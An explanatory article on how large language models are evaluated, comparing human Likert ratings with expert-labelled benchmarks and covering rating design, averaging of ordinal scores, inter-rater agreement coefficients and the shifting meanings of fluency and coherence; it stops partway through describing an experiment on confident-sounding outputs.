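# Human ratings and expert-labelled benchmarks for evaluating large language models, and why both struggle at scale

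## Two ways to judge a language model

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them for tasks such as translating, summarising, writing code and answering medical questions. Anyone choosing between two models, or deciding whether a new version improves on the old one, needs a measure of how well each works. An evaluator gives each model a set of inputs and turns its responses into a numerical score.

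Evaluators mostly score a language model in one of two ways. In human-based evaluation, people read the model's outputs or talk with the model, and their judgements determine the score. This is slow and expensive. In supervised-signal evaluation, a program compares the outputs with answers that people, often experts, prepared beforehand. This is fast and cheap to repeat, but it works only where someone can specify a right answer in advance, which is seldom possible for a conversation.

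### What a model produces, and why it is hard to score

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the computation again until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product, which Chang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models*, write in essentially this form:

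P(reply | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × … × P(last token | prompt, all earlier tokens)

The software usually picks words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different replies. The calculation also doesn't check whether a reply is correct. Training can give a high probability to a sentence that is false or useless, so judging a reply requires a standard from outside the model.

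That standard is awkward to apply automatically. Suppose a question asks who wrote *Middlemarch*, and the answer on file is "George Eliot". A model that replies "Mary Ann Evans, under a pen name" is right, but a program that searches for the words on file will mark it wrong. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, call this the Key Problem. The same idea can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for deciding whether two wordings mean the same thing are themselves language models, the kind of system being tested. An evaluator can avoid the problem by restricting answers to, say, four lettered options, which a simple program can check. Otherwise, the evaluator can use a metric, another model or people to grade the free text. Biderman and colleagues see significant trade-offs in all of these methods.

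Two good answers to the same request may differ in content as well as wording. If the request is for a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler, one good letter might be firm and cite the lease, while another might be friendly and propose a date for the repair. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls tests of this sort "open-ended". They have many possible correct responses, and objective grading criteria are often hard to define. Even a perfect method for checking whether two texts mean the same thing would be little help in grading the letter, because good letters can say different things.

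### The division and the two complaints

The names of the two methods come from *Beyond Static Datasets* (Li, Li and Liu, 2023), which sorts existing evaluations into "human-based" and "supervised signal-based". In machine learning, a supervised signal is the known correct output for an input, here the label an expert has given a question. The paper gives one example of each kind.

Li and colleagues use the Turing test as their example of human-based evaluation. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a less ambiguous one based on a game. An interrogator in a separate room questions a man and a woman, preferably by teleprinter, and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator errs as often as before. In the version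 that Li and colleagues describe, the hidden players are a language model and a human, and the interrogator has a limited time to tell them apart. There is no answer key, so the interrogator's decision is the result.

The other method is a static benchmark, a fixed set of inputs with reference labels and a scoring rule, all the same for every model. In mathematical question answering, for example, a dataset pairs each problem with its answer, so a question about the average speed of a train that covers 180 kilometres in three hours has the label "60 kilometres per hour". A program compares the model's outputs with the labels, so nobody has to read them, and the score might be the share that match.

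The Turing test is a slightly misleading example of human evaluation. The interrogator converses with the model, whereas much human evaluation asks raters to judge finished outputs. The test also measures whether a machine can pass for a person, which is different from whether its answers are useful. Li and colleagues also give a more typical example, the Likert rating, in which a rater scores a quality such as fluency or coherence on a short ordered scale, commonly 1 to 5.

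They grant that human-based evaluation is flexible, and their only complaint is that it is "costly and time-consuming", so nobody can apply it to many models across many tasks. They also grant that supervised-signal evaluation is efficient, and note that researchers already use it on a large scale for translation, reasoning and code. Their main complaint about it is that the datasets are static, so no method built on them can test a model's "deep interaction ability". By deep interaction they mean an exchange in which a user reads a reply, objects to part of it, gets a revision and objects again. Their second complaint is that a model plays only one role within a dataset, although one programmer may want it to write code and another may want it to review code.

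Enough money could, at least in principle, resolve the complaint about human judges, but it could not make a fixed list of questions respond to what a model has just written. The complaint about roles is the weakest, because a benchmark's maker can add a second dataset in which the model reviews code, so the limit applies to each dataset rather than to the method. All these complaints rest on argument. The experiments in *Beyond Static Datasets* put four models through games and joint tasks to test a framework in which models interact with one another, and they do not measure what human judges cost or how far benchmark scores mislead.

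Few dispute the trade-off. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice about its draft guidance, the US standards agency NIST recommends automated benchmarks to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. It also acknowledges that these benchmarks cannot meet every aim an evaluator may have.

### People stand behind both methods

Other writers draw the line slightly differently. Chang and colleagues divide evaluation into automatic and human, according to whether a computer can calculate the criterion, and *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) still sorts methods into manual and automatic. Supervised-signal evaluation depends on people too, although the word "automatic" can suggest otherwise. Before it runs, someone has to choose the question, decide what counts as correct and write the rule for comparing answers. Dhar,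 Peng and Søgaard (2026) review four decades of writing on the subject in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*. The concerns they collect about reference labels are about people: mistakes, uneven expertise, annotators' biases, and questions on which competent annotators disagree.

The two methods differ in when the human judgement happens. A rater judges after the model has answered, so they can give credit for something nobody expected. Chang and colleagues favour human evaluation for many writing tasks for this reason, since a model's text may be better than the standard answer. But each rating applies to only one output, so the next model's output needs a new rating. An expert who writes a label judges before any model has answered, and the same label can be used to test any number of models, provided the expert foresaw the forms a good answer could take. A tired rater's mistakes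 affect a few scores, whereas if a label is wrong, every model that answers correctly loses a mark until someone fixes the label.

Several common methods mix the two:

- Preference votes, such as those on the public website Chatbot Arena, where users compare replies from anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer, are human-based evaluation, although Chang and colleagues list the site among benchmarks that apply automatic evaluation.
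- With an expert-written rubric, which sets out scoring levels and what a response must contain to reach each, specialists fix the standard beforehand, but a person or a program still has to apply it to each answer afterwards.
- A model judge is a language model that scores another model's outputs in place of a person, and human judgement stays in the background as the reference against which, according to *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), researchers validate such automated evaluators.

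### Reliability and validity

A score from either method can be unreliable or invalid, and the two faults are easy to confuse. If a tape measure has lost its first centimetre, it will give the same length for a shelf every time, but that length will always be a centimetre too long. The measurement is reliable because repeating it gives the same result, but it is not valid because the result is wrong. An elastic tape would be unreliable, since it would give a different length each time.

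*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) states a general rule from psychological testing that high reliability is necessary for high validity but does not guarantee it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes the same distinction in terms of error. Random error, which scatters repeated results, is a problem of reliability, while systematic error, which pushes them all in one direction, is a problem of validity. Averaging many measurements reduces random error but not systematic error.

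Human ratings are most obviously unreliable when two raters disagree, or when one rater gives the same output a different score a week later. A benchmark that compares short answers with fixed labels always scores the same output the same way, but the model may write a different output on the next run. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) also counts the stability of a result from one version of a model to the next as a kind of reliability, one with no close counterpart in surveys of people.

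A score for helpfulness or mathematical reasoning is harder to validate than a tape measure, which can be checked against another tape. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that such concepts are abstract and contested, and that there are no directly observable, universally agreed scores to compare a measurement with. Evaluators therefore have to gather indirect evidence, such as whether the score predicts what it ought to predict. Wallach and colleagues also insist that validity depends on the use. The share of arithmetic problems a model gets right may be a good measure of whether it can do arithmetic but a poor measure of whether it can teach a child arithmetic, so evidence for the first use does not carry over to the second.

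### What "at scale" means

Saying that a method does not work at scale is vague unless you specify what is growing. Four quantities matter, and the two methods struggle with growth in different ones.

The first is the number of models and versions. Raters judge particular outputs, so every new version needs a new round of judgements. If three raters score 200 outputs from each of five models on four criteria, they make 12,000 judgements, and a sixth model adds another 2,400. A static benchmark needs only computing time for the sixth model, with no new labels. This is the great advantage of supervised-signal evaluation, though heavy reuse of the same questions causes other problems.

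Benchmarks are hard to extend to new tasks and languages. Labelled arithmetic problems are no use for testing legal contract review, which needs new questions and lawyers to answer them. Translating an existing test may not be enough for a new language. Chang and colleagues describe a medical benchmark based on Chinese language and culture, whose makers worried that English-based tests might not fit the local context. Human ratings are easier to adapt because the same rating form works for a poem or a contract summary, but they still require raters who know the language and the subject.

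Chang and colleagues list six criteria, or qualities for human raters to judge: accuracy, relevance, fluency, transparency, safety and alignment with human values. Each added criterion gives raters another question to answer for every output. Benchmarks have a different problem, because an answer key can often settle accuracy but not fluency. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that deciding to automate creates pressure to measure qualities that a machine can easily score, at the expense of the quality the evaluator cares about.

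The last quantity is the number of turns, where a turn is one message from the user or the model. A benchmark's author can write the user's first message in advance, but each later one depends on the model's replies. Even if a user had only three plausible responses at each point, four more user messages would give 81 conversations to prepare for, and each would suit only a model that had replied as the author expected. A person can simply continue the conversation, though longer conversations take more of their time. It also begins to matter who gives the score. Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, distinguish the experience of the user who took part from an outsider's assessment, and a rater who reads a transcript can provide only the latter.

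## How a Likert rating becomes a score

A score such as 3.8 out of 5 for coherence is the average of many people's ratings. It depends on who gave the ratings, what question they answered and how the evaluator combined the answers. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, describe a rating study in enough detail to follow from start to finish. They compared four programs that summarise news articles, and treated the reference summaries supplied with the articles as a fifth system. The programs are old, but evaluators still collect ratings of language models in much the same way.

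### From a question to a ranking

An evaluator starts by choosing a criterion. Steen and Markert chose coherence, and ran a second study on repetition. They left out fluency because their early trials suggested that recent programs already wrote too fluently for raters to tell them apart. They also avoided judgements of content, since raters would have had to read each article as well as its summary. A badly chosen criterion can ruin a study even if everyone rates carefully, because ratings cannot rank systems that all earn top marks.

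The criterion then needs a definition, because even simple questions can confuse raters. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, borrow the example "Is there a dog in this image?" A rater may wonder whether a toy dog, a dog half out of the frame or a wolf counts. One remedy is to have a few people look for ambiguous cases and add some of these to the instructions, with the right answers, before the main rating begins. But if the instructions become too long to remember, raters work slowly and agree with each other less.

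The points on the scale need labels, or one rater's 3 may mean "acceptable" and another's "poor". In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 people rated chatbots' answers against an expert-approved reference answer on a five-point scale, where 1 meant "completely unfaithful", 2 "mostly unfaithful" and 3 "partially faithful". The range of the scale matters too. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six language models scored the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The students' average scores matched the models' best on the 0-to-5 scale and worst on the 0-to-10 scale.

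Next, the evaluator picks the outputs to rate. Steen and Markert drew 100 articles at random from a large news collection, which gave them 500 summaries. Of the 95 rating studies from 2017 to 2019 that they surveyed, 51 used fewer than 35 documents. With so few, one or two odd articles can decide which system scores highest. Easy inputs are also a problem because weak and strong systems may handle them equally well.

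The choice of raters depends on the criterion. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, recommends domain experts for clinical safety, because non-experts miss subtle but dangerous errors, and ordinary users for satisfaction. Steen and Markert recruited 60 native English speakers through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants, which seems reasonable for judging whether a news summary is coherent. Training helps raters use the scale in the same way. Aledhari and colleagues calibrated their raters and report an intraclass correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean that raters gave identical scores.

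Raters shouldn't know which system wrote each answer, because a company's reputation may affect the score. Hiding the names isn't enough if the same model always appears first, so Elangovan and colleagues advise shuffling the order as well. Shuffling doesn't prevent the halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises the score for a particular quality. People tend to believe text that is easy to read, so they may rate a fluent answer as more accurate than it is. Elangovan and colleagues sampled 19 papers from leading medical journals and found that nine used Likert ratings to judge factual correctness and completeness. They suggest breaking an answer into separate facts and checking each one.

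Steen and Markert split the articles into 20 blocks of five. Three raters judged all 25 summaries in each block, and nobody judged more than one block, which made 1,500 ratings. A harsh rater therefore lowered the scores of all five systems together, without distorting the comparison between them. If different people had rated different systems, a system could have scored lower because its raters were stricter. The small blocks also limited each rater to 25 summaries, whereas each of Aledhari and colleagues' raters judged 620 answers, enough for tiredness to matter. Even without fatigue, raters are not perfectly consistent. Elangovan and colleagues cite research on recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed a rating when they rated the same item again soon afterwards. Middling ratings changed more than extreme ones.

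The evaluator then averages the ratings. On the seven-point coherence scale, the best program scored 5.25 and the worst 3.52. The reference summaries came third with 4.33, ahead of a program with 4.17, but that gap was not statistically significant. A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, and researchers usually accept a gap as real if the result is below 5%.

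The usual significance tests treat every rating as independent, which is wrong when the same few people supply all of them. If one of three raters likes a system's style, that preference affects a hundred of its ratings. Steen and Markert simulated studies in which all the systems were equally good and the same three raters judged every summary. Standard tests reported a difference in about 40% of these studies, instead of the expected 5%. Readers often cannot check for this problem, because 58 of the 95 studies in the survey did not report the total number of raters. Many evaluators don't test for significance at all. Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, found that the share of text-generation papers using statistical inference fell from 32.6% in 2022 to 28.0% in 2024.

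### Likert's scale and the single question

A Likert scale, named after the psychologist Rensis Likert for his 1932 work, is a set of related statements, each with its own ordered responses, rather than one question with five answers. To measure how well people like a chatbot, a researcher might ask how far they agree with statements such as "It is easy to use", "Its answers are clear" and "I would use it again". *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) explains that Likert added up or averaged each person's responses and analysed the result.

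Someone who rates a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 answers only one such question, which methodologists call a Likert item or a Likert-type item. Adding up five items gives a whole-number score from 5 to 25 instead of 1 to 5, and misreading one statement then moves the score only slightly instead of changing the whole result. Some evaluators still use a method closer to Likert's. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026), a study of chatbots that adapt to what the user knows, measures accuracy, comprehensibility and satisfaction with several 1-to-5 questions each, and combines the answers for each quality before analysing them.

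### The dispute over averaging

Ratings are ordinal data, so the points have an order but no fixed distances between them. The step from 3 to 4 may be larger or smaller than the step from 1 to 2, but an average treats all the steps as equal.

Suppose raters give model A's four outputs 3, 3, 3 and 3 on a five-point scale, and model B's 1, 3, 3 and 4. Model A has the higher mean, 3.00 to 2.75. But the numbers are only names for the categories. Syiem and Velloso point out that the letters A to E would do as well, or the numbers 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41. If we rename the fourth point 6 and the fifth point 7, the order of the categories and the raters' choices stay the same, but model B's mean rises to 3.25, above model A's.

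The ranking flips because B produced both the best output and the worst one. To choose between the models, someone has to decide whether the rise from a 3 to a 4 makes up for the fall from a 3 to a 1, and the ratings don't contain that information. If B had scored 3, 3, 3 and 4, it would have beaten A under every renumbering that kept the order.

Even with equal steps, rounding can put two systems in the wrong order. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, imagine a rater who perceives quality on an evenly spaced scale from 0 to 5 and rounds up to the next whole point. Suppose one system's two texts are each worth exactly 3.0 to this rater, and another's are worth 2.1 and 3.1. The first system is better on average, 3.0 against 2.6. After rounding, the first system still averages 3.0, but the second gets a 3 and a 4 and averages 3.5. This reversal can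 happen only if the true averages are less than a point apart, but new systems often improve on old ones by less than that.

*Crowd-sourcing NLG Data* (2016), which reports mean ratings of crowdsourced sentences, cites several methodologists who defend averaging, including Norman (2010), who wrote that researchers could average "with no fear of coming to the wrong conclusion". One practical argument is that tests that use means are better at detecting real differences than tests that use only the order of the ratings, and they still work when the steps between ratings are somewhat uneven. Syiem and Velloso themselves think that assuming equal steps is unlikely to do harm if researchers state the assumption openly.

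Much of this defence concerns Likert's summed scales, though. According to Syiem and Velloso, researchers disagree about those but largely agree that nobody should analyse a single item as if its steps were equal. Most evaluators of language models use single items. Syiem and Velloso also cite work by Liddell and Kruschke showing that treating the steps as equal can create false differences, hide real ones and reverse the order of two groups. Few evaluators give reasons for either choice. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a survey of 38 text-generation papers with Likert ratings, in which 31 treated the steps as equal and one gave a reason.

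Averaging is probably safe when one model receives more high ratings and fewer low ones than another, because changing the spacing between the points cannot then reverse the result. It is risky when the averages are close and one model's ratings vary more than the other's. Percentages can hide the assumption that the points are equally spaced. Aledhari and colleagues convert each rating into a "deviation" from the reference answer by subtracting it from 5 and dividing by 4, so each step counts for 25 percentage points. Their headline figures, 47.0% for Claude and 80.5% for ChatGPT, correspond to mean ratings of about 3.1 and 1.8. These figures measure distance from the reference answer rather than overall quality.

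The simplest alternative is to report how many ratings fell on each point. A reader who sees "four 3s" for A and "one 1, two 3s and one 4" for B can tell that B is erratic, which a doctor choosing a model might care about more than the mean. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* criticises evaluators for routinely leaving out the spread of their ratings.

Ordinal regression goes further. It assumes that a rater has a continuous impression of quality and that thresholds divide it into the points on the form. Researchers estimate the thresholds from the data, so the steps need not be equal. Steen and Markert used a model of this kind:

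logit P(rating ≤ c) = threshold for c − (system effect + rater effect + article effect)

The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is 0 when p is 50%. Suppose the threshold for a rating of 3 or lower is 0, and the rater and article are average. A system with an effect of 0 then has a 50% chance of being rated 3 or lower. For a better system with an effect of 1, the logit is −1 and the chance falls to about 27%. The rater effect accounts for harsh and generous raters. Steen and Markert also allow for raters preferring different systems, which guards against the false differences described earlier. But the basic model assumes that a better system is less likely to fall below any given threshold, so it fits an erratic system like B poorly.

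Syiem and Velloso recommend ordinal regression, but few people use it. Among the analyses of ordinal data in 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human-computer interaction, they counted ten that used ordinal regression and 71 that used some form of analysis of variance, a standard test that compares means.

Garces Arias and colleagues are more cautious. In effect, they consider every numbering of the points that keeps their order, and rank one system above another only if it does at least as well under all of them. This would leave models A and B unranked, which avoids claiming more than the ratings support but gives little help to someone who has to choose between them.

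### How far raters agree

Before trusting any of these summaries, a reader needs to know whether the raters agreed with one another. A simple percentage of matching ratings is misleading, because two people who give nearly everything a 5 will often match by luck. Krippendorff's alpha is a common correction for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, defines it as:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

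The observed disagreement is the average gap between ratings of the same output. The expected disagreement is the average gap between any two ratings in the study, whichever outputs they belong to. Alpha is 1 if raters always agree, 0 if they agree no better than ratings paired at random, and negative if they agree less than that. *Beyond correlation* (2024) explains that for ordinal ratings, a larger gap should count as a larger disagreement. Squaring the difference does this and keeps the arithmetic short, but it again relies on the assumption that the steps between ratings are equal.

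Here are two small studies, each with two raters and four outputs:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied ratings | 1, 1 | 2, 3 | 4, 4 | 5, 5 | 0.95 |
| Nearly all 5s | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 4 | 0 |

In both studies the raters match on three outputs and differ by one point on the fourth, so the observed disagreement is 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25. Eight ratings make 28 pairs. In the varied study, the squared differences across those pairs add up to 151, so the expected disagreement is 151 ÷ 28, or about 5.39. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.25 ÷ 5.39, or 0.95. In the other study, only the seven pairs that include the lone 4 differ, each by one point. The expected disagreement is 7 ÷ 28, or 0.25, so alpha is 0, and it would still be 0 if the raters had judged 100 outputs and matched on 99.

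The alpha of zero means that the ratings give no evidence that the raters can tell one output from another, not that the raters disagreed. Perhaps all the outputs were excellent, or perhaps both raters were clicking 5 without reading, and alpha can't be used to tell which.

Cohen's kappa also corrects for chance but applies to two raters, and its weighted version gives partial credit for near misses. The intraclass correlation suits continuous scores. Gwet's AC1, and its ordinal version AC2, estimate chance agreement differently, so lopsided ratings affect them less. For the study where nearly all ratings were 5s, AC1 is about 0.74. The same ratings can therefore show very poor or fairly good agreement depending on the coefficient, and James warns against comparing values across coefficients. Labels such as "moderate" and "substantial" agreement have no universally accepted cut-offs.

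A comparison between systems can be reliable even when alpha is low. In Steen and Markert's studies, alpha was only 0.22 for coherence and 0.27 for repetition, where most ratings were the maximum of 7. But when they repeatedly split the ratings into two halves with no raters or articles in common, the systems' average scores in the two halves correlated at 0.96 for coherence and 0.95 for repetition. The raters' disagreements about individual summaries largely averaged out, although five systems is a small number for a correlation.

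### Sliders and comparisons

A slider from 0 to 100 avoids rounding ratings to a few points, but it is still a direct rating, in which the rater scores each output by itself. One person may stay between 60 and 80 while another uses the whole range, which gives the second person's likes and dislikes more influence on the average. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend giving raters examples of the best and worst possible outputs so that everyone's scale has the same ends. This can work for translation, but short stories have no single best output to use as an example.

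Comparative rating avoids the problem by having raters judge outputs against each other:

- In ranking, a rater puts several outputs in order. If there are no real differences, the order may be arbitrary, which Steen and Markert suspected had happened when they asked people to rank summaries by repetition and didn't allow ties.
- In pairwise choice, a rater picks the better of two outputs. Some forms also record how much better it is. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), reviewers chose between "A clearly better", "A slightly better", a tie and the two matching options for B.
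- In best-worst scaling, a rater marks only the best and worst of a small set. With four outputs, these two choices settle five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown.

Evaluators often turn pairwise choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each system a positive strength, and the probability that X beats Y is X's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. A system with strength 3 should therefore beat one with strength 1 in three-quarters of comparisons. These scores are only relative, so the top system may still be bad. Simple choices also don't record how much better the winner was. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that a system can win most comparisons and still be the worse choice if it sometimes fails catastrophically.

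Their own proposal leaves that trade-off to the raters. After reading outputs from both systems, each person estimates how likely they are to prefer one system to the other. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested the method on stories written by people and by different sizes of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Based on earlier research, they expected five preferences, mostly for larger versions over smaller ones. The new method recovered all five, while average ratings on a five-point scale recovered two. This is good evidence against the averages, provided the expected preferences were correct.

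### How common Likert ratings are

Despite these objections, Likert ratings have become more popular. In *Never Truly Out of Fashion*, Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek (2026) searched 24,291 papers on text generation for keywords about evaluation methods. The papers were published between 1952 and 2025 and come from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on computers and language. Of the 8,894 that reported human evaluation, 19.0% mentioned Likert ratings, more than any other format, while 13.2% mentioned ranking or pairwise comparison and 0.8% mentioned best-worst scaling. The share mentioning Likert ratings rose from 13.8% in 2015 to 28.7% in 2025, when they were also the most common format. Post-editing, in which people correct a system's text, was the most common format in 2014 and 2015 but later fell to 6.1%.

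The true figures are probably higher, because a keyword search misses papers that describe a 1-to-5 question in other words. Schmidtová and colleagues call their counts a conservative lower bound. Steen and Markert instead read 58 summarisation papers from 2017 to 2019 and found Likert-type ratings in 32. Some of the gap between that share and the keyword counts may reflect the subject, since more than half of the larger collection is about machine translation, which has its own rating methods. The rise over time is also less certain than the two percentages suggest, because the collection covers only nine major publication venues after 2022 and many more before.

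## What fluency and coherence ratings measure

Fluency and coherence are among the qualities that raters judge most often. Of the papers with human evaluation that Schmidtová and colleagues found, 22.5% mentioned fluency and 16.6% mentioned coherence. Researchers use both terms to mean several different things. An answer can also score high on both and still be wrong.

### Sentences and the whole text

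*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) defines fluency and coherence in terms that suit most written texts. Its raters scored summaries of 100 news articles from 1 to 5, and these two criteria came from the guidelines of an earlier series of summarisation competitions. Fluency is "the quality of individual sentences". A fluent summary has no formatting problems, capitalisation errors or obviously ungrammatical sentences that make it hard to read. Coherence is "the collective quality of all sentences". A coherent summary builds from one sentence to the next rather than being a heap of related facts.

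Suppose someone asks why the Moon has phases. Here are three possible answers, with the scores that a rater who followed these definitions might give:

| Answer | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon takes about a month to circle the Earth. However, many craters cover its surface. The Sun is a star. Half of it is always bright. | 5 | 1 |
| The Sun it always light up one half of Moon. When Moon go round the Earth, we are see different amount of this half. So the shape look like changing, from thin to full and back. | 2 | 5 |
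| The Moon shines by reflecting sunlight. As it circles the Earth, our planet's shadow covers a different part of it each night. That is why we sometimes see a crescent and sometimes a full disc. | 5 | 5 |

Each sentence in the first answer is well formed, but "however" joins two unrelated facts, and "it" could mean the Sun or the Moon. The second answer has language mistakes in every sentence, but its explanation is correct and in a sensible order. The third answer earns full marks for fluency and coherence but is false, because the Earth's shadow causes lunar eclipses, not the Moon's phases. We see phases because we view the Moon's bright half from different angles.

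An evaluator needs another criterion to catch the third answer. Fabbri and colleagues also asked about consistency, meaning whether the source article supports everything in the summary. A consistent summary can still be false if the article is wrong.

Real summaries can also score well on one criterion and poorly on the other. A summary of a story about a palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover had unclear pronouns, and three experts gave it an average of 4.7 for fluency but 2.7 for coherence. Another, which included the words "camera camera camera", got 1.7 for fluency and 3.3 for coherence. The difference is especially clear in programs that copy whole sentences from an article, because journalists wrote the sentences but didn't intend them to be read in that order. One of these programs averaged 4.90 for fluency and 3.22 for coherence.

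Fluency and coherence both mean something different in conversation. The *SummEval* guidelines treat sentence fragments as a fault, but "About six, probably" is a natural reply to "When will you be home?" Raters of dialogue have to judge fluency by how people talk rather than by the grammar of written prose.

Coherence changes more, because a reply also has to fit the turns before it. Suppose a user asks whether a museum opens on Mondays, and a chatbot replies, "The café serves lunch until three. After that, you can still buy cake." The two sentences fit together, so a rater who saw only the reply might give it a 5, but one who also saw the question would score it much lower.

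It isn't obvious how far back in a conversation a rater should look when judging coherence. *Disentangling the Properties of Human Evaluation Methods*, by Belz, Mille and Howcroft, collects definitions of coherence from published studies. One is based on whether a question fits the previous ones, another on whether a reply stays on the topic of the conversation, and a third on whether it is comprehensible and relevant to the user's request. If someone mentions a nut allergy and later asks for a cake recipe, a recipe for walnut cake could score well under the second and third definitions because it is on topic and relevant to the request, even though it ignores the allergy.

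### One name, several measurements

Studies define fluency differently. *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations for Guiding Evaluation Design* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) quotes three definitions from papers published in the same year. One study described its raters as "judging the question fluency", without explaining the term. Another defined fluent text as "grammatical and syntactically well-formed", and the third as text that "follows the grammar and accords with the correct logic".

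The choice of definition affects the scores. The first Moon answer has perfect grammar, so it would get a 5 for fluency under the second definition. Under the third, it would lose marks for its broken logic, which *SummEval* would count against coherence instead. If one study reports a fluency of 4.6 and another 4.1, the gap may come from the definitions alone.

Belz, Mille and Thomson propose a standard list of 114 criteria, which they drew from surveys covering 933 evaluation experiments. To decide whether two experiments share a criterion, they ask what each one considers a better system to be. They then sort the criteria by three properties:

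- What the rater compares the output with. Fluency needs only the output itself, while judging whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning also needs the original text.
- Whether the output can be perfect. A text with no grammatical errors is as grammatical as it can be, but a text with no errors may still be less fluent than another. For other properties, such as complexity, more may be better or worse depending on the purpose.
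- Whether the criterion concerns form, content or both. Grammar is a matter of form, and a grammatical sentence can be nonsense.

Coherence is hard to place in this scheme. Belz, Mille and Thomson describe it as a property of the whole output that flaws in either form or meaning can damage, but they also list it under content.

Papers often use "fluency" and "coherence" as names for other criteria. In *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots*, Liang and Li (2021) surveyed 105 papers and found that nearly half of the "fluency" ratings really measured grammaticality or naturalness. Half of the "coherence" ratings measured relevance, consistency or whether the chatbot kept track of the context. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) examined 165 papers on text generation and found 204 names for criteria, which they reduced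 to 71 distinct criteria. "Fluency" stood for 15 different criteria or combinations of criteria, and "coherence" for eight.

These counts depend on guesswork, since just over half of the 165 papers defined none of their criteria. Howcroft and colleagues tested their labelling on ten other papers. Nine of them worked separately, and their agreement about which criterion each evaluation measured was only 0.12 on Krippendorff's alpha. The exact figure of 15 therefore deserves little weight. The low agreement among specialists also suggests that most readers can't tell from a paper what its raters judged.

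Raters given the same definition may still score a text differently. Howcroft and colleagues found 50 cases in which a single question covered two or more criteria, such as fluency and grammaticality. A rater who finds a text grammatical but awkward then has to decide how much each criterion counts, and another rater may decide differently.

### Whether raters keep the criteria apart

Even with clear definitions, raters may not judge each quality separately. Belz, Mille and Howcroft report that researchers often find correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 between criteria that sound very different, such as readability and similarity of meaning. A correlation of 1 would mean that one score predicts the other perfectly. Some of these researchers had collected the ratings separately to stop one judgement from influencing another.

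When ratings on different criteria are highly correlated, raters may be forming one overall impression and repeating it for every criterion, or the better systems may really be better on all of them. The correlation can't show which explanation is right, and it depends heavily on which systems the evaluator includes.

*Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports ratings from 1 to 7 for answers by 16 language models in ten languages. The models' average scores for naturalness and coherence correlate at about 0.98. Among the ten best models, the correlation drops to about 0.69, because this leaves out several small models that did badly on both criteria. In *SummEval*, the experts' average scores for fluency and coherence correlate at about 0.61 across 17 summarisers, so those experts clearly distinguished between the two criteria.

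Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested raters more directly by mixing normal replies with ones that the same model had written for a different request. A misplaced reply deserves a low mark for relevance, but it is no more likely to contain a factual error or contradict itself. The raters marked these replies down for relevance. They also reported more factual errors and contradictions, although the instructions told them to judge facts independently of the request. They did not rate the replies worse for repetition or formatting.

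This suggests that raters can separate qualities that are easy to see, such as repetition, but rely on a general impression for those that take work to check. *SummEval* partly fits this pattern, because its crowdworkers gave similar scores on all four criteria even where the experts' scores differed. Hosking and colleagues think that precise instructions, examples and knowledgeable raters would reduce the problem but not remove it.

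### Fluent, confident and wrong

It may not matter much if raters mix up fluency and coherence, because people usually want both. It matters more if good writing makes a false answer seem true, which is the halo effect that Elangovan and colleagues warn about. The psychological research they cite covers not just writing style but also findings that repeating a claim can make it seem truer and that a native speaker can seem more truthful than someone with a foreign accent.

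Most of this research concerns people's reactions to other people's statements, and Elangovan and colleagues argue that it also applies to language models. Hosking and colleagues ran an experiment on model outputs, but varied confidence instead of fluency. They gave models hidden instructions to answer either in a cautious, uncertain way or with authority. Crowdworkers then marked errors in the replies, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 for each type of error themselves.

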